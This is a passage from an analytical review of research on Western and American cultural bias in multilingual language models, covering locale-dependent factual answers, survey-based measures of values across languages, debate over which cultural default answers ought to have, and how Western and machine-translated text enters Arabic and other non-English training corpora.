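*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) also found that models don't default to American answers for every kind of fact. When asked to guess a user's country without any clues, models usually declined, and their most common guess was the United States. But when asked about a temperature, distance or size in a picture, they mostly answered in metric units.

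Mor-Lan and colleagues then repeated their test with the country named, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Models still made mistakes, and the American answer made up a larger share of the mistakes in more accurate models. Among models that got more than 70 percent right, the correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.64. The researchers conclude that the American default persists as models improve. However, the share can rise even as the number of American answers falls. If one model makes 40 mistakes, 8 of them American, and a better one makes 10, 4 of them American, the share doubles from 20 to 40 percent while the number of American answers halves.

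### Large and small countries that share a language

A reply can avoid the United States and still be wrong for the person asking. Someone in Port-au-Prince who asks in French for the emergency number has no use for the one in Paris. To measure this, Mor-Lan and colleagues counted how often replies matched each country's answers and compared its share of the matches with its share of the answers in the dataset:

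R(c) = observed share of country c / expected share of country c

An answer that several countries have in common counts for all of them. A score of 1 is neutral. For example, if Haiti's expected share were 14 percent and its observed share were 10 percent, its score would be about 0.7.

In French, France scored above 1, while Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo scored below 1. In Spanish, models favored Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In English, they favored the United States and neglected South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

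Countries with more speakers of a language generally did better, but with diminishing returns. A country with ten times as many speakers as another scored about 0.19 higher on average. Mor-Lan and colleagues call models "demographic probability engines", which overstates the case, because their best formula based on population explains only 41 percent of the variation between countries. The Democratic Republic of Congo has tens of millions of French speakers, far more than Belgium or Switzerland, yet models still neglect it. The amount of text that people in each country publish online is another plausible cause, but the study didn't test it.

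Part of the problem may be that models know less about some of these countries. For *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Wikipedia articles into more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture and a similar set about Spain. Every model they tested in Spanish did better on the questions about Spain, by about 2 percentage points for Mistral Large and 10 for the smaller Qwen 2.5. Those questions may have been easier, since the two sets come from different articles. The pattern fits the models' neglect of Honduras and Bolivia in LocQA, but it doesn't explain why models favor Mexico and Argentina.

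### Arabic, and chatbots that know the user's location

LocQA leaves out Arabic, the language of the best-known research on Western bias. Five of its 11 non-English languages come from Western Europe, so the average of 0.24 is weak evidence about Arabic, Bengali or Swahili. The score also counts only American answers. If a model answered a Hindi question with a British rule, the score would not rise unless the American rule was the same.

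For *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) translated 3,000 English questions into seven other languages, including Arabic, and labeled those whose answers depend on the language or region. For example, "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" refers to New York in English, but in Korean it can refer to the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. In Arabic, Gemma 3 answered only 12 percent of these region-dependent questions exactly right, compared with 37 percent of the others. Its English score also fell, from 59 to 38 percent, so the region-dependent questions were probably harder in general, but the drop was proportionally steeper in Arabic. Roh and colleagues graded answers only as right or wrong, so their scores don't show how many of the wrong answers were American.

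Real chatbots may also be given the user's location, which LocQA leaves out. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (Col and Chan, 2026) points out that companies often add it to the prompt without the user seeing it. This should help with a question about emergency numbers, but it affects other answers too. When Col and Chan added a country to prompts that had nothing to do with place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned that country in 4 to 16 percent of its replies, depending on where in the prompt the country appeared. Without a location, such mentions were close to zero. When Qwen3-8B was given Kiribati as the user's location and asked for a metaphor about time, it wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati.

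## Social norms and moral values in non-English answers

A moral question rarely has one answer that everyone in a country accepts. If someone asks a model in Hindi whether a daughter may move to another city against her parents' wishes, no reply will match the views of all Indians. Researchers who look for a Western default in values therefore compare models' answers with opinion surveys, which record how many people in each country hold each view. They have found that the language of a question often changes the values in the answer, but it is much less clear that the change brings the answer close to what speakers of that language think.

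### How survey studies work

Most of the questions come from three sources. The World Values Survey has asked adults in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and morals since the 1980s. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, runs similar international polls. The Values Survey Module, developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, uses 24 questions to score countries on six dimensions. These include individualism and power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal).

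A typical World Values Survey question is whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. Researchers put it to a model many times and compare the answers with those of a national sample. If 20 percent of a country's respondents choose trust, but the model's answer is trust in 80 of 100 runs, the model is far from that country on this question. Repeating the comparison over many questions shows which countries' answers the model's answers most resemble.

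Some researchers ask for the model's own opinion, which chatbots often refuse to give. Others ask what the average person thinks, or have the model invent replies from several people. The last two methods come closer to testing the model's default, as long as the prompt names no country.

Many studies use the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from the World Values Survey. The map condenses ten indicators, listed in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), into two scores.

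| Axis | Answers typical of the low end |
|---|---|
| Survival (left) to self-expression (right) | Security matters more than self-expression; not very happy; wary of other people; would not sign a petition; homosexuality is never justifiable |
| Traditional (bottom) to secular-rational (top) | God is very important; children should learn obedience and faith before independence; abortion is never justifiable; strong national pride; more respect for authority |

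To place a country, researchers first standardize its average answer on each indicator, which gives the number of standard deviations between that answer and the international mean. If z₁ to z₁₀ are the standardized answers, the country's position is

x = Σ aₖzₖ and y = Σ bₖzₖ

Factor analysis, a statistical method, chooses the weights a and b so that the two scores preserve as much of the variation between countries as possible. Protestant Europe is at the upper right, the English-speaking countries are lower on the right, and many African and Muslim-majority countries are at the lower left. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cautions that the map shows how societies relate to one another and does not rank them. Researchers can place a model on the map by applying the same calculation to its answers.

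In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) used 12 models to repeat a well-known study that had found OpenAI's models close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the cultural map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half, including four from Chinese companies. The other two were Llama 3.1, which refused questions about homosexuality and abortion, and the Arabic model AceGPT, which refused questions about national pride.

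Because the models were scattered widely across half of the map, the result is better evidence of a broad lean than of a resemblance to any one country. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked every question in English, so their study can't show how the Chinese models would have answered in Chinese.

### How the language of a question changes the answer

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour, reports that language clearly affected the models' answers. Lu, Song and Zhang gave the same psychological tests in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They collected 100 responses per language for each test, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025).

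Some of the tests measured social orientation. People with an independent orientation put personal goals first, while people with an interdependent orientation put the group first. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pictures of overlapping circles that represented how close two people are. Other tests measured cognitive style. For example, an analytic thinker tends to attribute a colleague's mistake to the colleague's character, while a holistic thinker tends to attribute it to the situation.

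In Chinese, both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers than in English. Psychologists have long reported the same differences between Chinese and American people. The pattern appeared in both an American and a Chinese model, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to explain it. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes a test in which GPT, asked to recommend an insurance slogan, leaned toward one about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English. These differences are good evidence against the idea that a model has one set of Western values and merely translates them.

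Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute the finding, objecting that Lu and colleagues tested two models with only 4 to 12 items per task and did not release the items. They wrote their own versions of the tasks, with 30 to 60 items in each of the four main experiments, and gave them to eight models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Language had no overall effect in any of the four experiments. A few models' answers changed with the language on particular tasks, but no model's did so consistently. The journal rejected the critique, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the original conclusions.

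These experiments differ from the original in ways that could hide an effect. Sun and Wang required the models to justify each answer, which the original did not. In the experiment on explaining behavior, they also told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it may have removed the difference Sun and Wang were testing for. The critique is still a good reason to doubt that the effect is large in every model and on every task.

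Other research suggests that language matters but that its effect is hard to predict. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared English prompts that named the user's country with the same prompts in the user's language. Switching from English to the user's language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, by similar amounts. Naming the country shifted the answers of all three models tested toward collectivism, by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations.

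The results on moral judgment are similarly mixed. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages. In five of the languages, the models mostly used utilitarian reasoning, judging acts by their consequences, but in Hindi they more often appealed to duties and rules. This difference doesn't establish that Hindi speakers would reason that way about the same dilemmas.

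*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) discusses earlier work that gave models a questionnaire on moral foundations, the basic concerns behind people's moral judgments. The models rated purity as more important in English and French than in Chinese and Japanese. A low rating for purity is one of the usual signs of a Western skew, so on this measure the models looked more Western in the Asian languages.

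The views a model learns from text in a language may also differ from those of the language's speakers. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Researchers writing in Nature found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media had entered training data and could influence such answers. Such a shift is local in one sense, but it follows the government's position and may not match public opinion.

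Most of these studies also don't show whether the effect comes from the language of the question or the language the model reasons in. A model can receive a question in Hindi and reason about it in English before replying. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that researchers usually vary only the language of the question, or change both together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

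### Why a shift can leave a Western lean

Lu and colleagues compared each model's answers in two languages. This shows which way the answers shift, but not how close the Chinese-language answers are to those of Chinese people. A model's answers can shift far toward those of Chinese people and still be closer to those of Americans.

Luther and Brown (2025) measured both in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*. (Psychologists use "WEIRD" for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.) They gave Hofstede's questionnaire in English and Chinese to two DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Each model completed it 20 times in each language. Luther and Brown then added up the gaps between the model's scores and each country's scores on Hofstede's six dimensions, so a smaller total means a closer match. The table shows the average totals across the six models when they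 were not told to represent a country.

| Language of the questions | Distance to the United States | Distance to China |
|---|---|---|
| English | 109 | 225 |
| Chinese | 145 | 191 |

Asking in Chinese moved the models' answers away from the United States and toward China, but on average they remained closer to the United States. GPT-4.1 was an exception, since its answers in Chinese came within 90 points of China, Luther and Brown's threshold for a strong match. The DeepSeek models' answers stayed closer to the United States in both languages, although a Chinese company built the models.

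Part of this American lean may come from the scoring. Luther and Brown added a constant to each dimension to center the models' range of scores on 50, so a model's distance from any country depends partly on that choice. The United States is also closer to 50 than China on five of Hofstede's six dimensions, so a model with middling scores will look more American than Chinese. Such scores seem common, as *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries bunched near the middle of almost every dimension.

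The same problem may explain an odd result in Luther and Brown's companion study, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025). The study asked questions only in English. Five of the eight models scored closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scored closest to Iran. Iran's scores are near the middle on most dimensions, so this is weak evidence that either model reflects Iranian values.

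Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used a method that doesn't depend on Hofstede's dimensions. They asked models in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese to imagine surveying a group of people on a topic, without saying where those people lived. GPT-3.5 labeled each imagined reply as for or against, which gave the share in favor of each topic. The researchers ranked the topics by that share and correlated the ranking with one from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. A correlation of 1 means the model and the population rank the topics identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

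One study counted a model as biased toward the United States if its answers matched American opinion better than opinion in the countries where the language is native. It tested six models, three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three from OpenAI. Five were biased in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. All six were biased in English, where they matched Americans better than other English speakers. The Danish and Dutch results are hard to explain if language alone sets a model's values, because nearly everyone who writes in those languages lives in one or two countries. However, the results concern an American lean within the West, so they provide little evidence about Arabic or Hindi.

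The best correlations between models and populations were only about 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. Danish opinion therefore predicts American opinion much better than any of these models did, and a model with an American bias may still represent Americans badly.

Models with a better command of a language did not reliably match people's values more closely. Among the Gemma models, the more skilled ones matched better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched worse.

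### Whether survey answers measure values at all

A model's answers can depend on details unrelated to values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. They changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries used for comparison.

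The answer options can also affect the results. Earlier research forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries, and its choices appeared to favor some nationalities over others. Khan and colleagues found a similar hierarchy when they forced a choice, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how serious the problem is. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

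NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the variation in a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the variation when the wording changes, and σ_culture is the variation between different models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise exceeds the differences between models, which happened in 49 of 117 cases (42 percent). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, about the distance between some countries.

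These objections are strong against ranking models by their exact positions, but weaker against the claim that models in general lean West. If all the models gave nearly the same Western answer, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio could be very large, even though the shared lean would be obvious. Random noise should also scatter models in all directions, but under neutral instructions, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half. Friendly and combative tones both tended to push models further toward self-expression and secular values, so wording can still exaggerate the lean.

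*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) found less instability, reporting that models expressed similar values when researchers reworded prompts within one language, but notably different values when they changed the language. Khan and colleagues also say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. But the noise may be worse outside English. Rystrøm and colleagues found that models were less consistent with their own earlier answers than repeated samples of people were with each other, particularly in the three languages other than English. A result from one Danish or Hindi wording therefore deserves little trust until it holds across several wordings.

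Like other cultural tests, survey studies that use national averages hide disagreement within a country, though comparing the spread of opinion can help. If 60 percent of a country's people accept divorce, a model that accepts it every time matches the majority but represents the country badly. Rystrøm and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing shares in favor. Their method still treats a country as one population, which they acknowledge may be too simple.

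Answers to abstract questions may also be a poor guide to what people want in a particular situation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants filled in value questionnaires and said which values should come first in realistic situations, such as family disputes. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted those priorities, and a person's priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Models simulating members of these communities produced a narrower range of values than the participants did.

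Some researchers have responded by dropping the direct questions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) places models on the Inglehart–Welzel map according to how they respond to short scenarios. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) compared what people in nine countries said was most important in their own culture with what models emphasized when describing those countries. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the match was worse for countries culturally more distant from the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend. Nine countries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that imported questionnaires don't explain all of the Western bias.

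### Which default an answer should have

Scoring a model by how closely it matches a national sample means assuming that local opinion is the right default. That assumption is a moral position, which people can reject even if they agree on every measurement.

For the Hindi question about the daughter who wants to move away, the case for following the local majority is that most people who write in Hindi live in India, so Indian views are the best guess when nothing else is known about the user. Many such questions are also practical. If the daughter wants to know how her relatives will react, an answer based on family life in California is wrong. Yao and colleagues argue that individual preferences can't settle questions like this, because the right behavior also depends on relationships and shared expectations.

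But the daughter may be asking a chatbot because she disagrees with the people around her. A model that always sides with the majority would repeat the answer she has already heard at home, and it would also give the majority's view to every religious minority and dissenter in the country. It could also present official opinion as public opinion, as the answers about China suggest.

The model could try to stay neutral by describing what is at stake for the daughter and her parents, explaining who holds which view, and leaving the decision to her. This appeals to a company whose product advises people in nearly every country, since even a slight push in one direction could influence millions of them. But a neutral answer is hard to write. Treating the move as the daughter's personal choice already favors individual autonomy over family duty, which is the point in dispute. Refusing to answer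 is neutral in a sense, but it doesn't help her.

Models could also adapt to the individual user, an option the CAMeL paper raises for Arabic speakers abroad. The same person might want different defaults for different tasks. A Syrian in Berlin, for example, might want Syrian recipes, German tenancy rules and no assumptions about her religion. Conversely, MIT Sloan notes that many people in Singapore and Malaysia use chatbots in English, and so may receive individualist advice that fits neither country.

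Adapting answers to the user works best when the user has said what they want. Otherwise the model must guess from a name or location, which invites stereotyping, or the company must collect personal data. A model that adapts completely to each person may also just repeat that person's opinions.

All three approaches raise the question of whether some judgments should stay the same everywhere. In survey data used in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025), 91 percent of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. Few people would want a model to be more tolerant of wife-beating when asked in Tajik. Human rights are a possible basis for keeping such judgments constant, and they are not purely Western, since the regional charters of Southeast Asia, the Arab world and Africa also commit governments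 to dignity and equality.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict in practice. They compared the answers of five models with those charters and with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they conclude that less Western models violated human rights more often. Their figures support this only weakly. Under the Universal Declaration, BLOOM, the least Western model, had the highest rate of violations, at 15.6 percent. But Qwen, also among the less Western models, had a rate of 14.0 percent, almost the same as the 13.9 percent for GPT-3.5, which they rank as the most Western. Llama 3 was more Western than Qwen but had a higher rate, 14.7 percent. Five models with such small differences are not enough to show that reducing a Western lean puts rights at risk.

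It is also hard to decide which judgments belong on the fixed list. For example, the researchers who checked these results by hand disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates anyone's rights or is just a preference. A long list would bring back much of the Western default, but a very short one would not protect women and minorities from the local majority's views.

The conflict is smaller when a model describes a norm without endorsing it. If a woman asks in Tajik about her violent husband, the model can warn her that her neighbors may take his side and still tell her that the violence is wrong. A survey that scores answers by how close they are to the average Tajik response would count that second judgment as bias.

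## Western content in Wikipedia, news and web text written in other languages

A model trained on billions of words of Arabic can still lean toward the West, partly because Arabic speakers write about much more than their own countries. Arabic newspapers cover American elections, Arabic encyclopedias have articles on Belgium, and Arabic sports sites follow the English Premier League. Some Arabic text was also translated from English, by people or by machines. Software that sorts web pages by language labels all of this as Arabic because it checks the words and letters, not the subject or origin. A corpus can therefore be entirely in Arabic and still mention a Western city such as Manchester more often than an Arab capital such as Muscat.

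### Six Arabic corpora compared

Naous and colleagues compared six Arabic corpora commonly used for pretraining to find out which kinds of text contain the most Western material. They trained a separate, very simple model on each corpus and calculated its CBS, the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the Western entity a higher probability, on CAMeL's grounded prompts. The table lists the corpora from most to least Western, except that the last three, which all scored low, are not ranked.

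| Corpus | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic Wikipedia | The edition as of September 2020 | Most Western |
| OSIAN | 3.5 million news articles from 31 outlets, almost half of them from international or foreign outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and CNN | Second |
| OSCAR | The Arabic part of Common Crawl | Third |
| 1.5 Billion Words Corpus | 5 million articles from ten local news outlets in eight Arab countries | Low |
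| Assafir | Articles from a Lebanese newspaper | Low |
| Tweets | 60 million Arabic tweets | Low |

Wikipedia's first place is awkward for developers, who often treat it as one of the best sources of training text.

The simple models were 4-gram models, which predict a word from the three words before it by counting. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the three preceding words, the probability that w₄ comes next is

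P(w₄ | w₁ w₂ w₃) = count(w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄) / count(w₁ w₂ w₃)

If a three-word phrase occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, 30 times before kabsa and 12 times before lasagne, then kabsa has a probability of 0.03 after that phrase and lasagne 0.012, so the Arab dish is the more probable of the pair.

A 4-gram model suits this comparison because its probabilities are ratios of counts from its training text, so differences in score between 4-gram models have to come from the text. The probabilities of a model such as Jais also depend on its size, its vocabulary and how its developers trained it. Naous and colleagues left out smoothing, a standard adjustment that gives unseen phrases a small probability.

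The comparison may still be unfair to Wikipedia. The prompts came from tweets, mostly in dialect, so a corpus of tweets contains many similar phrases. Wikipedia articles are in formal Arabic and rarely use the first person, so they will contain few matching phrases, and Wikipedia's score may be based on only a few of them. Prompts taken from news or reference works could produce a different ranking.

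The experiment also cannot show that Western text in a corpus causes the bias in models. To test that, researchers would have to train the same model several times on corpora that differed only in their share of Western text. The scores of existing models provide little support for the idea. Google trained mBERT only on Wikipedia, yet it scored lower on the grounded prompts than the larger XLM-R, which was trained on web crawls. Training on tweets also made little difference. The large version of AraBERT scored 48.2 percent and its tweet-trained counterpart 46.5, but in the smaller size the tweet-trained model did slightly worse, with 50.3 percent against 49.3. These models differ in other ways too, so the corpus may still matter, but its place in the ranking poorly predicts how Western a model will be.

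### How much of each Wikipedia is about its own region

Each language edition of Wikipedia is a separate encyclopedia whose volunteers choose what to write about. In *Wikipedia Cultural Diversity Dataset*, Miquel-Ribé and Laniado (2019) estimated how much of each edition concerns the places where people speak its language. They matched every language with its territories, such as Italy, San Marino and part of Switzerland for Italian. Then they collected articles with a clear link to those territories, such as map coordinates, a place name in the title or a country of origin in Wikidata. A classifier trained on these articles sorted the less obvious cases. Parmesan cheese, for example, counts as local in the Italian edition. A person checked samples from ten editions and found about 3 percent of the classifications wrong.

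| Edition | Articles | Share about its own region |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1,110,617 | 51.0% |
| English | 5,676,573 | 44.2% |
| German | 2,195,308 | 33.7% |
| Russian | 1,481,560 | 32.2% |
| Malay | 306,055 | 22.1% |
| Persian | 629,125 | 21.9% |
| Swahili | 42,422 | 19.0% |
| Catalan | 584,760 | 17.1% |
| Zulu | 1,111 | 14.2% |

Across all 300 editions, the average share of local content was just under 16 percent and the median about 12. The other 84 percent of a typical edition includes more than Western content. In the Persian edition, for example, articles on photosynthesis and on Brazil both count as non-local. Editions in Western languages can also have a low local share, as the Catalan figure shows. The English figure is high partly because it covers 90 territories, including former British colonies where English is still an official language.

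The table also shows shares of articles, whereas a model learns from every word. Miquel-Ribé and Laniado observed that local articles tend to be much longer than the rest, so the local share of the text is probably higher than the local share of articles.

For Arabic, Wikimedia Commons' *The State of Cultural Diversity in Arabic Wikipedia 2019* (2019), the summary of a talk by Miquel-Ribé, puts the share of local content at around 40 percent, which would make the Arabic edition more local than the German one. Arabic Wikipedia can still be the most Western of the six Arabic corpora, because a Lebanese newspaper is likely to be more local than almost any encyclopedia.

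Volunteers add articles on foreign subjects to a Wikipedia edition by writing them from scratch or by translating existing articles, often from English, with a Wikipedia tool that drafts the translation. Bots, which are programs that edit automatically, can add articles much faster. For example, a bot can fill the same few sentences with the name, region and population of each French village in a database.

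*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found that about 28 percent of articles outside the English edition were near-duplicates. It counted articles as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity, the material they share divided by all the distinct material in both, was above 0.85. The share was 80 percent in Cebuano, a Philippine language with 6.1 million articles, 58 percent in Vietnamese and 47 percent in Swedish. But these articles are mostly very short, so they contained only 8 percent of the characters. A developer who filters out near-duplicates, as many do, will remove most of this material.

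### The Egyptian Arabic edition

Egyptian Arabic has had its own Wikipedia since 2008, separate from the main Arabic edition, which uses Modern Standard Arabic. Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews (2022), in *Learning From Arabic Corpora But Not Always From Arabic Speakers*, trace its growth from about 20,000 articles in mid-2019 to almost 1.6 million three years later, when it had only 190 active users. In June 2020 it gained about 253,000 articles, while the English edition gained 23,700 and the main Arabic edition gained 4,280.

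Most of these articles came from templates. Maher Baker, one of the most active contributors, described the method in his book *How I Wrote a Million Wikipedia Articles*. He drew on English Wikipedia and used Wikidata to list items that shared a property. Given a list of Italian footballers, for instance, a program can put each player's name, birthplace and date of birth into a ready-made Arabic sentence. It can produce thousands of articles this way without anyone having to write or check each one.

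By early 2024 the Egyptian edition had 1,621,745 articles and the main Arabic edition had 1,226,784, according to *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues, 2024). One registered user had created 88.6 percent of the Egyptian articles, and a second had created 7.0 percent. Both were administrators of the edition until May 2020, when Wikipedia's global administrators removed their rights, partly for creating articles on a massive scale without supervision. The record month followed in June 2020.

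Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia has much less text than its number of articles suggests. The researchers' software discards articles under 50 words, which removed more than half of the Egyptian edition's articles and 28 percent of the main Arabic edition's. The remaining articles contained 74 million words in the Egyptian edition and 265 million in the main one.

Template articles can be hard to filter out. Wikipedia's records list a human account as the creator of every article in the Egyptian Arabic edition, so a developer who removed only bot-made articles would keep all of that edition's template articles. In the main Arabic edition, by contrast, an approved bot called JarBot created 29 percent of the articles, and anyone can look up which ones.

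Alshahrani and colleagues argue that the template articles don't represent Egyptians or their culture. That is hard to dispute, but they didn't measure how many of the articles have Western subjects. They cite earlier experiments in which models trained on bot-made or template-translated articles had worse general performance than models trained on human-written ones. Those experiments don't show whether the articles make a model more likely to produce Western content, such as lasagne. The Egyptian edition is also separate from Arabic Wikipedia, so it can't explain why Arabic Wikipedia came first in the corpus comparison.

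### Machine-translated web pages

Web pages supply far more training text than Wikipedia does, and many of them exist in several languages. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied how common this is in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They took sentence pairs from Common Crawl that earlier researchers had matched as translations, and joined the pairs that shared a sentence. For example, if "hello" is paired with both the Spanish "hola" and the Portuguese "olá", all three form one group. The resulting collection has 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

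About 9 percent of the English sentences in the crawls had a translation somewhere, as did 17.5 percent of the French ones. The share was high in many languages with less text, although it could not be calculated for the 36 smallest. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for those in the ten languages with the least.

The more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were. Automatic quality scores, averaged over eight language pairs, fell from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most versions of the sentences that appear in many languages, and that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in smaller languages.

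Much of this text seems to have started in English. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5 percent of the sentences that existed in two languages and 40.1 percent of those in eight or more. The researchers then searched the web for 100 of the widely translated sentences. Most came from low-effort articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy, being taken more seriously at work or tips for new boat owners. The articles showed no signs of translation into English, so they were probably written in it. Publishers probably do this for advertising revenue, since they can write one cheap article, machine-translate it and earn money from it in many languages.

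Such pages could spread Western assumptions without mentioning Western food. If an American article on getting noticed at work recommends speaking up in front of the boss, the Swahili version will recommend it too. Food and drink made up only 0.9 percent of the widely translated sentences, compared with 1.7 percent of those in two languages. These pages are therefore a more plausible source of Western norms than of references to Western food. This is only an inference, because Thompson and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic, not by culture.

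Naous and colleagues looked for traces of translated English in the models themselves. Arabic speakers often omit the pronoun "I" because the verb form already shows who is acting, whereas English nearly always requires it. When the researchers deleted the pronoun from their neutral prompts, the average CBS fell in nearly all the multilingual models and half of the Arabic-only ones. This fits the idea that models have learned to associate English-sounding Arabic with Western subjects, but chance would also produce a fall in half of the Arabic-only models, and the changes were small. The score for AraBERT's smaller version fell from 51.7 to 50.1 percent, while that for MARBERT, another Arabic-only model, rose from 51.1 to 52.4.

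The crawls that Thompson and colleagues used date from December 2017 to February 2020. Since then, machine translation has improved and chatbots have made it much cheaper to produce text in any language, so their figures are a poor guide to the web of 2026. Low quality would also be a less reliable sign of machine translation now.

### Translated English in the training data of Jais

Developers sometimes translate English text because they can't find enough in the language they need. For the original Jais model, Sahu, Jia and colleagues (*Jais and Jais-chat*, 2023) assembled 72 billion tokens of Arabic, which they called the largest Arabic dataset in the world. About 18 billion of these tokens, or a quarter, were machine-translated from English. They translated Wikipedia and books because they considered them high-quality sources.

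| Type of text | Collected in Arabic | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.17 billion tokens | 3 billion tokens |
| Books | 1.8 billion tokens | 15 billion tokens |

For every token from Arabic Wikipedia, the dataset had about 17 from translated English Wikipedia. The translated books came from Books3, a mixture of English fiction and non-fiction. Novels are full of the details that CAMeL tests, such as names, meals and clothes, so translating English novels produces fluent Arabic text about characters with Western names eating Western food. The translated share is at least a quarter and may be higher, since the 25 billion tokens from one web collection may include pages that others had already translated.

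The developers of Jais had good reasons to train it on English Wikipedia articles translated into Arabic. Arabic speakers also ask about chemistry and world history, which English Wikipedia covers in more detail than the Arabic edition. The training data also included 232 billion tokens of English, so Jais would have learned a lot about the West even without the translations.

Any effect of the translated text on Jais's CBS, which was well below those of BLOOM and AceGPT, is hard to detect. To measure this effect, the developers would have to train a second Jais without that text.

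### What quality filters might do

Developers rarely train on everything they collect. Sahu and colleagues filtered documents using rules that have no obvious connection with culture. They removed documents that were very short or very long, had too little Arabic in them, or contained words of more than 100 characters. They applied these rules less strictly to Arabic than to English because they had less Arabic text.

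One common type of more selective filter uses a classifier trained to distinguish trusted text, such as Wikipedia articles and books, from random web pages. Developers keep the pages that most resemble the trusted text. They also typically repeat Wikipedia and books several times during training, as Thompson and colleagues note.

If Arabic Wikipedia is unusually Western, repeating it raises the Western share directly. A filter can do so as well. Let w be the Western share of a crawl, p the fraction of Western pages that the filter keeps and q the fraction of other pages that it keeps. After filtering, the Western share is

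w′ = wp / (wp + (1 − w)q)

If 20 percent of the pages are Western and a filter keeps half of those but only a quarter of the rest, the Western share rises to 33 percent, even though nobody chose pages by culture. This could happen if the filter keeps articles about Napoleon in formal Arabic but removes forum discussions in Moroccan dialect about weddings.

If p and q are equal, the share stays the same. The effect therefore depends on whether Western subjects are more common in text that sounds like an encyclopedia. The CAMeL comparison offers mixed evidence. Tweets, which are informal, scored low, but so did local newspapers, which are formal. A filter that accepted newspaper articles as readily as encyclopedia articles might do little harm.

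A filter could reduce the Western share by removing machine-translated pages, but some filters would probably increase it. Thompson and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model, predicted English sentences with versions in many languages more easily than other sentences of similar length. A filter that treats predictable text as good text would tend to keep those sentences. The researchers suggest treating a high number of language versions as a warning sign of machine translation.

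Naous and colleagues compared corpora but did not test filters, so their work supports this argument only indirectly. Researchers could test it directly with little compute by training one 4-gram model on a crawl before filtering and another on what remains, then comparing the models' scores.

### Tracing dishes and clothes to training documents

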